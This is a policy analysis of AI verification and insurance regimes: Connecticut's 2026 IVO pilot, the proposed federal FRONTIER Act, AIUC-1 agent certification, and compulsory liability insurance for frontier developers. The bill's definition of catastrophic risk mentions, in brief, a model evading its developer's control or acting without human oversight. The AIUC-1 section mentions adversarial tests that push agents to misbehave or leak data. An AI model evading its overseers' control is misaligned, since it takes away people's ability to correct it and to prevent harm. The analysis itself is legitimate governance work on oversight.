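California's SB 813 lets a state agency decide how an auditor becomes an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses or approves to check AI developers. Two other texts from 2026 give more detail. Connecticut has enacted a pilot for companies that volunteer, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers.

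### Connecticut's pilot

The pilot takes up seven pages of *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), a 153-page consumer protection law that also covers subjects such as mold removal and cannabis. It replaced an earlier version in Senate Bill 5, which the governor signed on May 27, 2026 (*Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut*, National Law Review, 2026). The earlier version would have had IVOs check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, but they now assess whether AI models meet standards that reflect best practice for preventing injury, property damage, and privacy and other harms.

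The pilot runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection will be able to approve up to five IVOs. It has not approved any yet because its authority hasn't begun. The department gets no new money for this work.

An applicant has to list the harms it wants to prevent. For each one, it proposes a definition of acceptable risk, a way to measure the risk, a numerical target and a plan for continuing to check the models it has verified. For example, an IVO for medical chatbots might propose that a model give dangerous dosing advice in no more than one of every 10,000 test conversations. It would have to explain how it chose that number.

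Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, also promoted this law. Its description of the IVOs as checking products against "safety standards set by the state" overstates the state's role, because the applicants write the standards, including the definition of acceptable risk, and the department approves them. Two IVOs could propose different limits for the same harm, and the act doesn't require the department to reconcile them. A company could apply to the more lenient IVO.

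Once approved, an IVO must report to the department every year and reassess a model after any material change to it, such as new training data. The act sets no rules on fees, so the company presumably picks its IVO and pays it. It doesn't define independence either, although the department's commissioner can remove an IVO that lacks it. The commissioner can also remove an IVO if its checks are misleading or ineffective, or if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and that harm reflects a serious flaw in the IVO's methods.

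The department must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, only 15 months after the pilot starts. By then the department will have had to design an application, choose IVOs and wait for them to find clients. The evaluators should be able to count the companies that joined and see whether the IVOs applied their own standards, but they probably won't be able to tell whether verified models do less harm.

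Virginia has gone less far, with a 2026 law that asks a state commission to study IVOs, according to Fathom.

### What verification is worth in court

Suppose a company's chatbot advises patients about their medicines, and an IVO has verified it against the risk of dangerous dosing advice. If a patient follows bad advice, falls ill and sues, the company can tell the jury about the verification, but the jury can still find the company negligent.

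The evidence is admissible only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only for a harm that the state approved the IVO to check. If the chatbot leaked patients' records, the dosing verification would be no help. A verification that covered only privacy would probably be of little use in court, even though privacy is one of the pilot's stated concerns. A company also can't use its verification to defend itself against the attorney general or a state agency.

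A company loses the benefit of the evidence rule if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The act states only that the rule "shall not apply" to such a company. *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026) interprets this to mean that the company can't use the evidence.

This is much closer to California's final rule, under which an audit counts as relevant evidence, than to the liability shield in the original SB 813. Like California's rule, it may add little to what courts already allow. Federal courts, which hear many lawsuits against large out-of-state companies, also use their own rules of evidence. Fathom calls the benefit "a meaningful market incentive", but a frontier developer would pay for verification on this basis only if it placed a high value on one state's evidence rule. A smaller company might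 benefit more from verification, for instance if hospitals preferred to buy a verified chatbot.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. It grew out of their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on June 4 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July bill keeps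 only the part about frontier developers.

The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

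The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It adds duties for two larger size classes.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
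| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | The same, plus a public safety framework and an annual audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus continuing assessment by an IVO |

A developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to enter a class. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would not count as large, however much it spent, unless an affiliated company had enough revenue. Such a laboratory could build a very dangerous model without needing an audit.

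A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator who wants to extend the law to more developers. But training methods are becoming more efficient, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today may take far fewer in a few years. If its developer then fell below the threshold, only Congress could bring it back under the law.

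### How much risk the bill allows

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve at least one of these:

- The model gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
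- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires the harm to come from a "single incident." A model that helped criminals commit a million separate $2,000 frauds would do $2 billion of damage without necessarily meeting it.

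An IVO would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The risk would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed it, considering the size and probability of each. Congress would thus define acceptable risk, though in very general terms, while Connecticut leaves that definition to applicants.

The test is also easier to pass than it sounds. If a model's benefits are worth $200 billion a year and it has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, far less than the benefits. Halving that risk for $10 million would prevent $5 billion in expected harm a year, but on a literal reading, the model passes without this precaution. A stricter test would require each further precaution that was worth its cost. The Under Secretary could partly address this weakness by using the bill's power to set minimum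 requirements for developers' frameworks and for the assessments.

The test also requires an IVO to have unusual skills. Specialists who can break a model's safeguards may not know how much the model will contribute to medical research, or how likely a terrorist is to use it. The developer will have its own estimates of the benefits, and a strong incentive to overstate them.

### Frameworks and audits

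Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, as they already must in California. The framework would describe how they identify dangerous capabilities, protect their models from theft and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Unlike California's law, the bill would have the government set minimum requirements for these frameworks. A developer that materially changed its framework would have 30 days to publish a justification.

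Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had complied with its framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. These auditors would not need a licence.

Like California's audits, these audits would not show whether the framework is adequate. For the very large developers, the bill therefore adds the IVO, which judges whether the framework and the company's actual safeguards are adequate. Its assessment covers models the developer uses internally as well as those it sells.

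To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan that sets out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on the decision.

### One developer's assessment

Suppose a very large developer hires an IVO, which sends in its first assessment report on March 1. The IVO has had access to unredacted records, staff and computer systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO must describe any serious limit on its access in the report. Suppose also that it finds the safeguards against biological misuse too weak and recommends a better filter. The following deadlines then apply:

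1. On March 1, the report goes to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. By March 15, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the filter.
3. By March 22, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. By March 31, the developer sends the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
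5. By September 1, the IVO must submit its next report. It can choose to report more often.

Suppose that on June 1 the IVO learns that an updated model can get around the new filter. The IVO has seven days to submit a supplemental report. If it submits the report on June 8, the developer must respond by June 15, the IVO must give its opinion by June 22, and the Under Secretary must receive both the response and the opinion by June 29. If the IVO concludes that the danger is an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

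Sending the first report to both parties at once is one of the bill's better ideas, because a developer can't withhold a bad report or persuade the IVO to soften it before an official has seen it. The supplemental reports help because a model can change a great deal between scheduled inspections.

### What happens if the developer refuses

The developer in this example could tell the IVO on March 15 that it did not intend to improve the filter. The IVO would presumably answer that this was inadequate, and the developer would pass that opinion on to the government. The developer would then have met every deadline. The bill requires it to describe its response to the recommended corrections but does not expressly require it to make them.

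The Under Secretary might be able to create such a duty, because the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But that phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, so a developer could argue that it covers only IVOs. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence that says whether the phrase also applies to developers.

The fines apply to clearer breaches, such as failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or misleading the government when responding to an assessment. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a breach that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general who join the scheme could sue to collect the fines.

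The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model only after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed on new findings. The Secretary would have to explain the basis for each order and describe any correction that would remove the danger. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

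This procedure is clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable. It would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still try to use export controls by giving a different reason. Courts couldn't review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final one replaced it. An order that lasted as long as Fable was unavailable, less than three weeks, might never reach a judge. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a much tighter limit, under which an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

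If a safeguard were inadequate but catastrophe were not imminent, the main pressure on a developer that refused to improve it would be publicity from a report that the developer had partly redacted. The Under Secretary could review redactions that officials considered too broad.

### The limit on state law

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is aimed at.

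The June draft would have frozen a wider range of state laws, but only for three years, whereas this limit has no end date. It also has no delayed start, so states could lose the power to enforce their frontier laws as soon as the bill took effect, even though developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. In the meantime, a state might argue that a law it had already passed isn't "new". Connecticut's pilot would probably survive, because it doesn't require anything of developers.

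ARI would let states go beyond the federal minimum. States could then still act if the federal regulator turned out to be weak, but developers might face several sets of rules.

### An opt-in scheme and a compulsory one

| | Connecticut | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nobody | Very large developers |
| Who writes the standard | Each IVO, with the department's approval | Congress sets a general test, and each IVO proposes how to apply it |
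| Who checks | Up to five approved IVOs | Any number of licensed IVOs |
| Who pays the IVO | No rule, so presumably the company | No rule, so presumably the developer |
| Who can punish the company | The IVO, by suspending verification | Courts, through fines, and the Secretary of Commerce, through emergency orders |
| What the company gains | Evidence for some private lawsuits | It avoids fines |
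| Who learns the result | The department gets annual reports, and companies must take part "transparently" | The government gets the full report and the public a redacted one |

Connecticut's pilot is private governance with a modest legal reward, while the federal bill is public regulation carried out by private verifiers. Very large developers couldn't opt out of the federal system, so Congress would not need to offer them a liability shield to get them to participate, and the bill doesn't include one. The bill is also stricter in form than Medicare's deemed status, under which a hospital can choose a state inspector instead of a private accreditor.

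In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom argues that lawmakers and the leading developers are converging on its model, in which companies opt in, government sets the standards, and the builder, tester and standard-setter are separate. But the FRONTIER Act isn't opt-in, and under both the Act and Connecticut's pilot the tester helps to write the standard. The convergence is mostly on the name and the use of outside experts. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, but it has an interest in the model's success. It is the model's main promoter, and it counted itself among the few organisations that could have qualified as certifiers under an early version of SB 813.

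### What would keep an IVO strict

Neither text adopts random assignment of verifiers to developers. Random assignment was part of the successful trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat. A very large developer would choose its own IVO and could replace it. The bill sets a general requirement that IVOs be independent of the AI industry but otherwise leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations.

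The bill would also remove most of an IVO's liability. If a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the IVO for property damage, however careless it had been. People who suffered serious physical injury, and the families of those killed, could sue only over wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The liability shield in SB 813 was for developers instead.

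This is defensible because an IVO with 50 employees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few people would start one if a single lawsuit could ruin them. But Congress could have capped the damages instead, so that an IVO would still have something to lose in court.

An IVO's main concern would therefore be keeping its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had ignored a sound recommendation. That exception would give an IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing.

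The threat of revoking a licence is weaker if there are only one or two IVOs, because revocation could leave developers with nobody to hire. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the size of the market and on whether IVOs are independent.

### Whether the government could inspect developers itself

Weil objects that a government with officials expert enough to police the verifiers could have those officials inspect the developers instead. The objection applies to both Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act.

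ARI starts from a similar idea. It wants government examiners to do all the checking at first, partly on the model of the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Private verifiers could help later, if enough competent ones existed, but they would judge only whether a developer was following its own framework. The government would still decide whether the framework was good enough, because that is a question of public policy. The FRONTIER Act gives that decision to IVOs instead.

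Fathom argues in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* that governments lack the speed and technical expertise to regulate AI alone. A supporter could add that checking a verifier's work takes less expertise than doing it, as with the repeat readings in Gujarat. An official who couldn't invent an attack on a model's safeguards might still be able to rerun one from an IVO's report.

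The bill provides some of the tools for this. The Under Secretary could see an IVO's supporting material and order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce earlier findings. If the first IVO reported that a filter had blocked 99% of attacks and a second one found 60%, officials could tell that something was wrong without advanced technical training.

The reply works less well for the harder decisions that the bill gives the same official. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that an applicant's methods are adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. If an IVO then approves a model and nothing goes wrong for two years, the Under Secretary would have to weigh the model's risks and benefits again to decide that the approval was still a mistake, which is the job the government had given to the IVO. The government would therefore do less work under the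 bill but still need most of the expertise.

It may also make that expertise harder to acquire. The bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to enter a developer's offices, question its staff or test its models, and the extra assessments would also come from IVOs. Officials would learn about frontier models mostly from other people's reports. ARI proposes that the government permanently carry out a share of the examinations, so that its staff stay competent and have their own results to compare with the private ones. The FAA had such a comparison when its inspectors and Boeing's worked alternate weeks.

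ARI thinks the government will eventually need private help because of "volume, not competence". Volume is a good reason for Medicare, which has thousands of hospitals to inspect, but a weak one for the FRONTIER Act at present. If six developers counted as very large, their IVOs would have to send the government at least 12 scheduled reports a year. Each would take a lot of work, but a well-funded government office could do some of them itself.

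Any organization that checks frontier models would struggle to find staff. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, discuss a different proposal, an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. (Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute.) The three consider people who can test frontier models properly the scarcest resource, and note that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. An IVO could pay more than a government agency, but several competing IVOs would divide a small pool of specialists, and many of the best candidates would come straight from the developers they would be checking. Nguyen and her colleagues would also bar AI companies from funding anyone who defines what "safe" means. The bill doesn't do this, since an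 IVO would propose its own tests and presumably be funded by developers' fees.

Fathom concedes that the market for verification has not yet appeared at scale. The FRONTIER Act depends on that market. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO starting one year after the Under Secretary licensed one with capacity for a client, so the requirement would never take effect if no organization qualified.

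## Insurers as private regulators

Some scholars want insurers to check AI developers, as they have long checked steam boilers, because an insurer that misjudges a client has to help pay for the damage. By contrast, a verifier that passed a dangerous model under the FRONTIER Act would mainly risk its licence.

An insurer governs through its contract. Suppose a warehouse owner wants fire cover. The insurer can inspect the building first, then refuse to cover it or insist on sprinklers. It can charge less if the owner installs better alarms, make the owner pay the first $50,000 of any loss, and return to inspect during the year. After a fire, it can refuse to pay if the owner broke the policy's terms. The insurer does this for commercial reasons. Trout (2026) explains in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that lower risks allow lower premiums, which attract customers,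 and that every loss prevented after a policy is sold saves the insurer money.

People with insurance have less reason to be careful, because someone else will pay for the harm. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only where insurers' precautions outweigh this moral hazard. Sometimes they do, as when insurers enforce safety codes or pay for research. In other cases, insurers have tried to win customers by setting premiums too low, or have encouraged clients to hide information that could help someone sue them.

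An insurer's power also depends on whether a company can operate without cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply. By contrast, American stunt pilots in the early 1920s could fly without insurance, so they could ignore the insurers' aircraft register.

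### Testing for the insurers' benefit

In the 1890s, fire insurers were covering buildings that used electricity, a dangerous new technology, and needed to know which equipment was likely to start a fire. In 1894 they backed a testing laboratory, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Because the insurers paid for fire damage, lenient tests would have cost them money.

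Manufacturers now pay UL for its tests, which gives it the same conflict of interest as any auditor paid by its client. Weil credits customers' demand for safe products with keeping the tests honest, but there are other safeguards. American workplace safety rules require many kinds of electrical equipment to be approved by a recognised laboratory, and a federal agency decides which laboratories qualify. Faults in appliances also tend to show up fairly quickly.

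Weil argues that UL's history supports involving insurers in AI, because UL earned its authority while it answered to them. This is a fair point about how to start a certifier, but UL's later record shows that a certifier can operate without insurers' money once customers and regulators insist on its mark.

Car insurers still fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), founded in 1959, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. Carmakers respond to the ratings because buyers read them, even though the institute can't fine a carmaker or take a car off the market.

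The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's ratings for pedestrian crash prevention are the closest parallel to frontier AI. Brakes that detect pedestrians mostly protect people other than the car's buyer, who may not want to pay for them. Insurers have a reason to want them, because nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability insurance and the insurer pays when a customer hits someone. But car insurers have millions of crashes a year to learn from, while insurers of frontier AI would have very few disasters to study, if any.

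### What insurers cover and exclude in 2026

Most business insurance predates generative AI and doesn't mention it. Insurers have therefore been covering many AI losses by default, which lawyers call "silent AI". For example, a general liability policy might pay if a chatbot's bad advice led to an injury, even though the insurer never considered chatbots when it set the premium.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" any system that can create text, images, audio, video or code (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Another removes cover only for advertising and personal injury claims, such as libel, and the third applies to products and completed work.

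Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to use ISO's generative AI exclusion forms or their own equivalents (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. CSIS cites reporting that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests.

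These numbers count filings, so they don't show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion and presented the filing as a way to keep its options open (aicentral, *The coverage gap*). Berkley's proposed wording was much broader than the standard form and would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In October, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

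Insurers have good reasons to be nervous about covering AI. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that approves a whole production run of defective goods, turning one mistake into thousands of claims. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so a single fault could affect thousands of an insurer's customers at once. Insurers usually can't see which models a customer runs or whether the customer's safeguards exist.

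A few specialists sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and recently covered a mortgage-screening tool after doing its own evaluation. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Beazley asks applicants how they govern their AI before insuring them. CSIS found that such policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

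CSIS describes the wider market as "regulating by withdrawal". An insurer that excludes chatbots altogether may discourage a company from using them, but the insurer has no reason to help make them safer. If it instead offers cover on condition that the company tests its chatbot, the company has a reason to test it.

### Certifying AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, certifies and insures AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing records with little supervision. Its standard, AIUC-1, contains more than 50 safeguards in six areas, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard. The consortium also includes large companies such as JPMorgan and Salesforce. A certificate lasts a year, and an outside auditor repeats the technical tests every quarter.

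Schellman, an American auditing firm, became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). It later tested the agents of Fieldguide, which makes software for accountants, using thousands of scenarios designed to make them misbehave. AIUC then issued the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*). AIUC-1's quarterly tests are useful because an agent that passes in January may behave differently in March if its developer has switched to a new model.

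In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, explains that it combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants assess a company's controls in areas such as data security. For instance, an accountant might check who can open a customer database, while the AIUC-1 tests check whether a stranger can prompt the company's AI agent to reveal the data. Desai calls the offering promising, but she runs Schellman, which sells these assessments.

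AIUC writes the standard with its consortium, approves the auditors and issues the certificates. IATA has similar control over airline audits, but AIUC's consortium includes companies that buy AI agents and would suffer if the agents failed. If AIUC also covers part of the losses a certified agent causes, it has the same reason to be strict that UL's founders had. AIUC has less to lose from a lenient decision when a company buys only the certificate.

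### Ordinary failures and catastrophic ones

Insurance for businesses that use AI agents covers losses such as a mistaken refund or leaked customer data. These losses are usually small enough for an insurer to pay, and as more businesses use agents, insurers will collect enough claims data to set sensible premiums. Certification also helps, because a company's customers want to know that its agent works.

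Insuring a frontier developer against a catastrophe differs from insuring a customer-service agent because there are only a few potential clients, and a single claim could exceed all the premiums an insurer had ever collected from them. The victims might never have used the developer's products. A certificate for a customer-service agent also doesn't show whether the company that trained the underlying model can stop it from helping someone attack a power grid.

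Frontier developers can't fully insure themselves even against their current lawsuits. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in coverage, according to CSIS. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Anthropic also warned investors in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover.

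### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

In July 2026 Weil proposed that the government require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers check the developers. An insurer could hire the same specialists that an independent verification organisation would, or pay an outside firm to test the models. The specialists would instead answer to a company that loses money if they are wrong. The insurer could keep monitoring the developer after selling the policy, and could refuse to renew it unless the developer fixed a problem.

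The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims. Weil thinks neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe. The developer would get no liability shield. Weil suggests that Congress could add the requirement to the FRONTIER Act.

Insurance has to be compulsory because a company has little reason to insure against harm it could never pay for. If bankruptcy limits a developer's losses to $100 billion, a policy covering the next $200 billion mostly protects the victims, so the developer would rather not buy it.

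Compulsory insurance also depends on the courts. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. A liability policy pays what the client owes, so if the developer owes nothing under the law, an unsafe model costs the insurer nothing.

Weil disputes the objection that nobody can price a risk without past losses to study, replying that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses, and that nuclear insurance pools priced coverage for reactors that had never melted down. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer coverage. It could base that price on a model's abilities, its safety tests and how the developer releases it, and charge more where evidence was limited. Developers could then lower their premiums by sharing more information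 with the insurer.

AI also changes too quickly for multi-year contracts. Under Weil's plan, each policy would cover the whole developer for one year, much as workers' compensation insurance covers an employer whose staff come and go. Minor updates would not require a new policy, but the insurer would reassess the risk for a new frontier training run or a decision to let the public download a model.

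Weil argues that an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford premiums that match the risks it creates. If a developer can't afford the premium for a practice, it should change the practice. This is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger. But a frightened insurer might charge too much or refuse to sell at all, and a legal duty to buy insurance would then amount to a ban.

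### The disappointing record of cyber insurance

The main evidence against Weil comes from insurance against hacking and data breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that more than two decades of this insurance did little to reduce policyholders' risk.

Cyber insurers lacked data because companies didn't have to report most attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. Attackers also changed their methods. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

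Most insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed important technical details. They based premiums mainly on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. Insurers could have inspected more thoroughly, but brokers and customers wanted a quick, easy process, and a strict insurer risked losing business to a lenient one. Even after an attack, insurers didn't always learn which safeguards had failed, because lawyers sometimes kept that information out of the records in case someone sued.

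Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be even harder to assess. They think insurers may help developers limit their liability without making their systems safer.

Some of these problems would be smaller for frontier developers. An insurer with thousands of small customers can't send experts to each one, but an insurer covering a single developer for billions of dollars could afford a permanent team. The concern about competition between insurers is harder to dismiss. Weil expects careless insurers to lose money by underpricing, but if claims are very rare, the managers who set the low price may have collected their bonuses and left before a claim is made.

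In his 2025 paper, Trout tries to solve this by removing most of the competition among insurers. He would require developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses, because customers already press companies to prevent ordinary product failures. One specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that it alone owns, because that would put no outsider's money at risk.

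*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) develops the idea of a mutual insurer owned by frontier AI developers. The mutual would enforce standards, review members' incidents and fund shared safety research. Unlike members of the Frontier Model Forum, its members would lose money when one of them caused a disaster. But this would still be industry self-regulation, because the developers would own the body that regulates them. They might also agree to be lenient about a risk that all of them wanted to take. Dattani, Trout and their co-author work at AIUC, which sells AI insurance and has a commercial interest in how lawmakers design this market.

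### When the harm is too large to pay for

A developer with $100 billion in assets might have a 0.1% chance this year of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. A $300 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, so society should want the developer to take it.

But the developer can lose only its $100 billion. Cutting the chance of that loss by 0.05 percentage points saves it $50 million on average, so spending $300 million to do so makes no commercial sense.

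If the law made the developer buy $200 billion of cover, hundreds of times what OpenAI reportedly has, the precaution would also save the insurer $100 million in expected claims. The insurer could pass that saving on through a lower premium. Together, the developer and insurer would save $150 million, only half of what the precaution costs. They would need to have $600 billion at stake between them before it paid for itself.

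Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, since an insurer can also go bankrupt. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any private pool of capital could cover. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers premiums don't reflect. The need for that oversight weakens his claim that the government could manage without AI expertise, because those are the dangers officials would have to understand best.

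He also argues that precautions such as better security against theft and closer monitoring of AI agents reduce both ordinary claims and the chance of a catastrophe, so an insurer that worries only about ordinary claims will still do some good. That is probably right for many precautions. In the example, though, the developer and its insurer will pay for the precaution only if it also prevents at least $150 million in ordinary losses.

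Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of a frightening but minor incident this year, and one in a hundred such incidents would turn into the $1 trillion disaster. If a court charged the developer $10 billion for each near miss, its expected bill would equal the expected harm of $1 billion, and it could afford to pay. However, the court would have to estimate the one-in-a-hundred figure from experts who disagree, and some disasters may come without warning.

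After some disasters, no damages award can compensate people. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil counts among these disasters human extinction and any event that stops the courts from functioning.

### Shared liability and government backstops

A scheme of shared residual liability could put more money at stake by making rival developers each owe part of the damages from a catastrophe that one of them caused. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that this would give developers a reason to monitor one another and slow their race. In the example, five rivals each liable for up to $60 billion would bring the total at stake to $600 billion, and the precaution would break even.

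But the rivals would receive half of that $300 million saving, or $30 million each. The developer would still spend too little unless the rivals could pressure it or share the cost. A mutual could do both by making the precaution a condition of cover.

The nuclear industry has a version of this system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reddy explains that operators must buy the maximum private insurance available, from a pool whose engineers work to prevent losses. After a major accident, every operator may also have to help pay the claims. This shared liability gave operators a reason to watch one another, and Reddy thinks it helped lead to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body. However, the act also protects nuclear companies from the largest claims by capping the industry's total liability for an accident at roughly $16 billion. A cap that low would leave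 the AI developer in the example with almost no reason to take the precaution.

Terrorism insurance relies on the government instead. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Under the act, the government shares the cost of very large losses, up to a combined limit of $100 billion a year. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining the nuclear and terrorism models, with compulsory private insurance as the first layer, an industry pool above it and federal reinsurance for the worst disasters. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI.

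A government backstop would compensate more victims and might persuade insurers to enter the market. If developers got it for free, it wouldn't make them more careful and could make them less so. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge each developer a fee based on its risk. The table applies such a fee to the example.

| Who would pay for the disaster | Harm with a price attached | Expected saving from the $300 million precaution |
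|---|---|---|
| The developer | $100 billion | $50 million |
| The developer and its insurer | $300 billion | $150 million |
| The developer, its insurer and five liable rivals | $600 billion | $300 million |
| The developer, its insurer and a government that charges a fair fee | $1 trillion | $500 million |

In the last row, the government covers the remaining $700 billion. A fair fee would start at $700 million a year and fall to $350 million once the developer had halved the risk. That $350 million reduction, plus the $150 million that the developer and its insurer save, gives the full $500 million.

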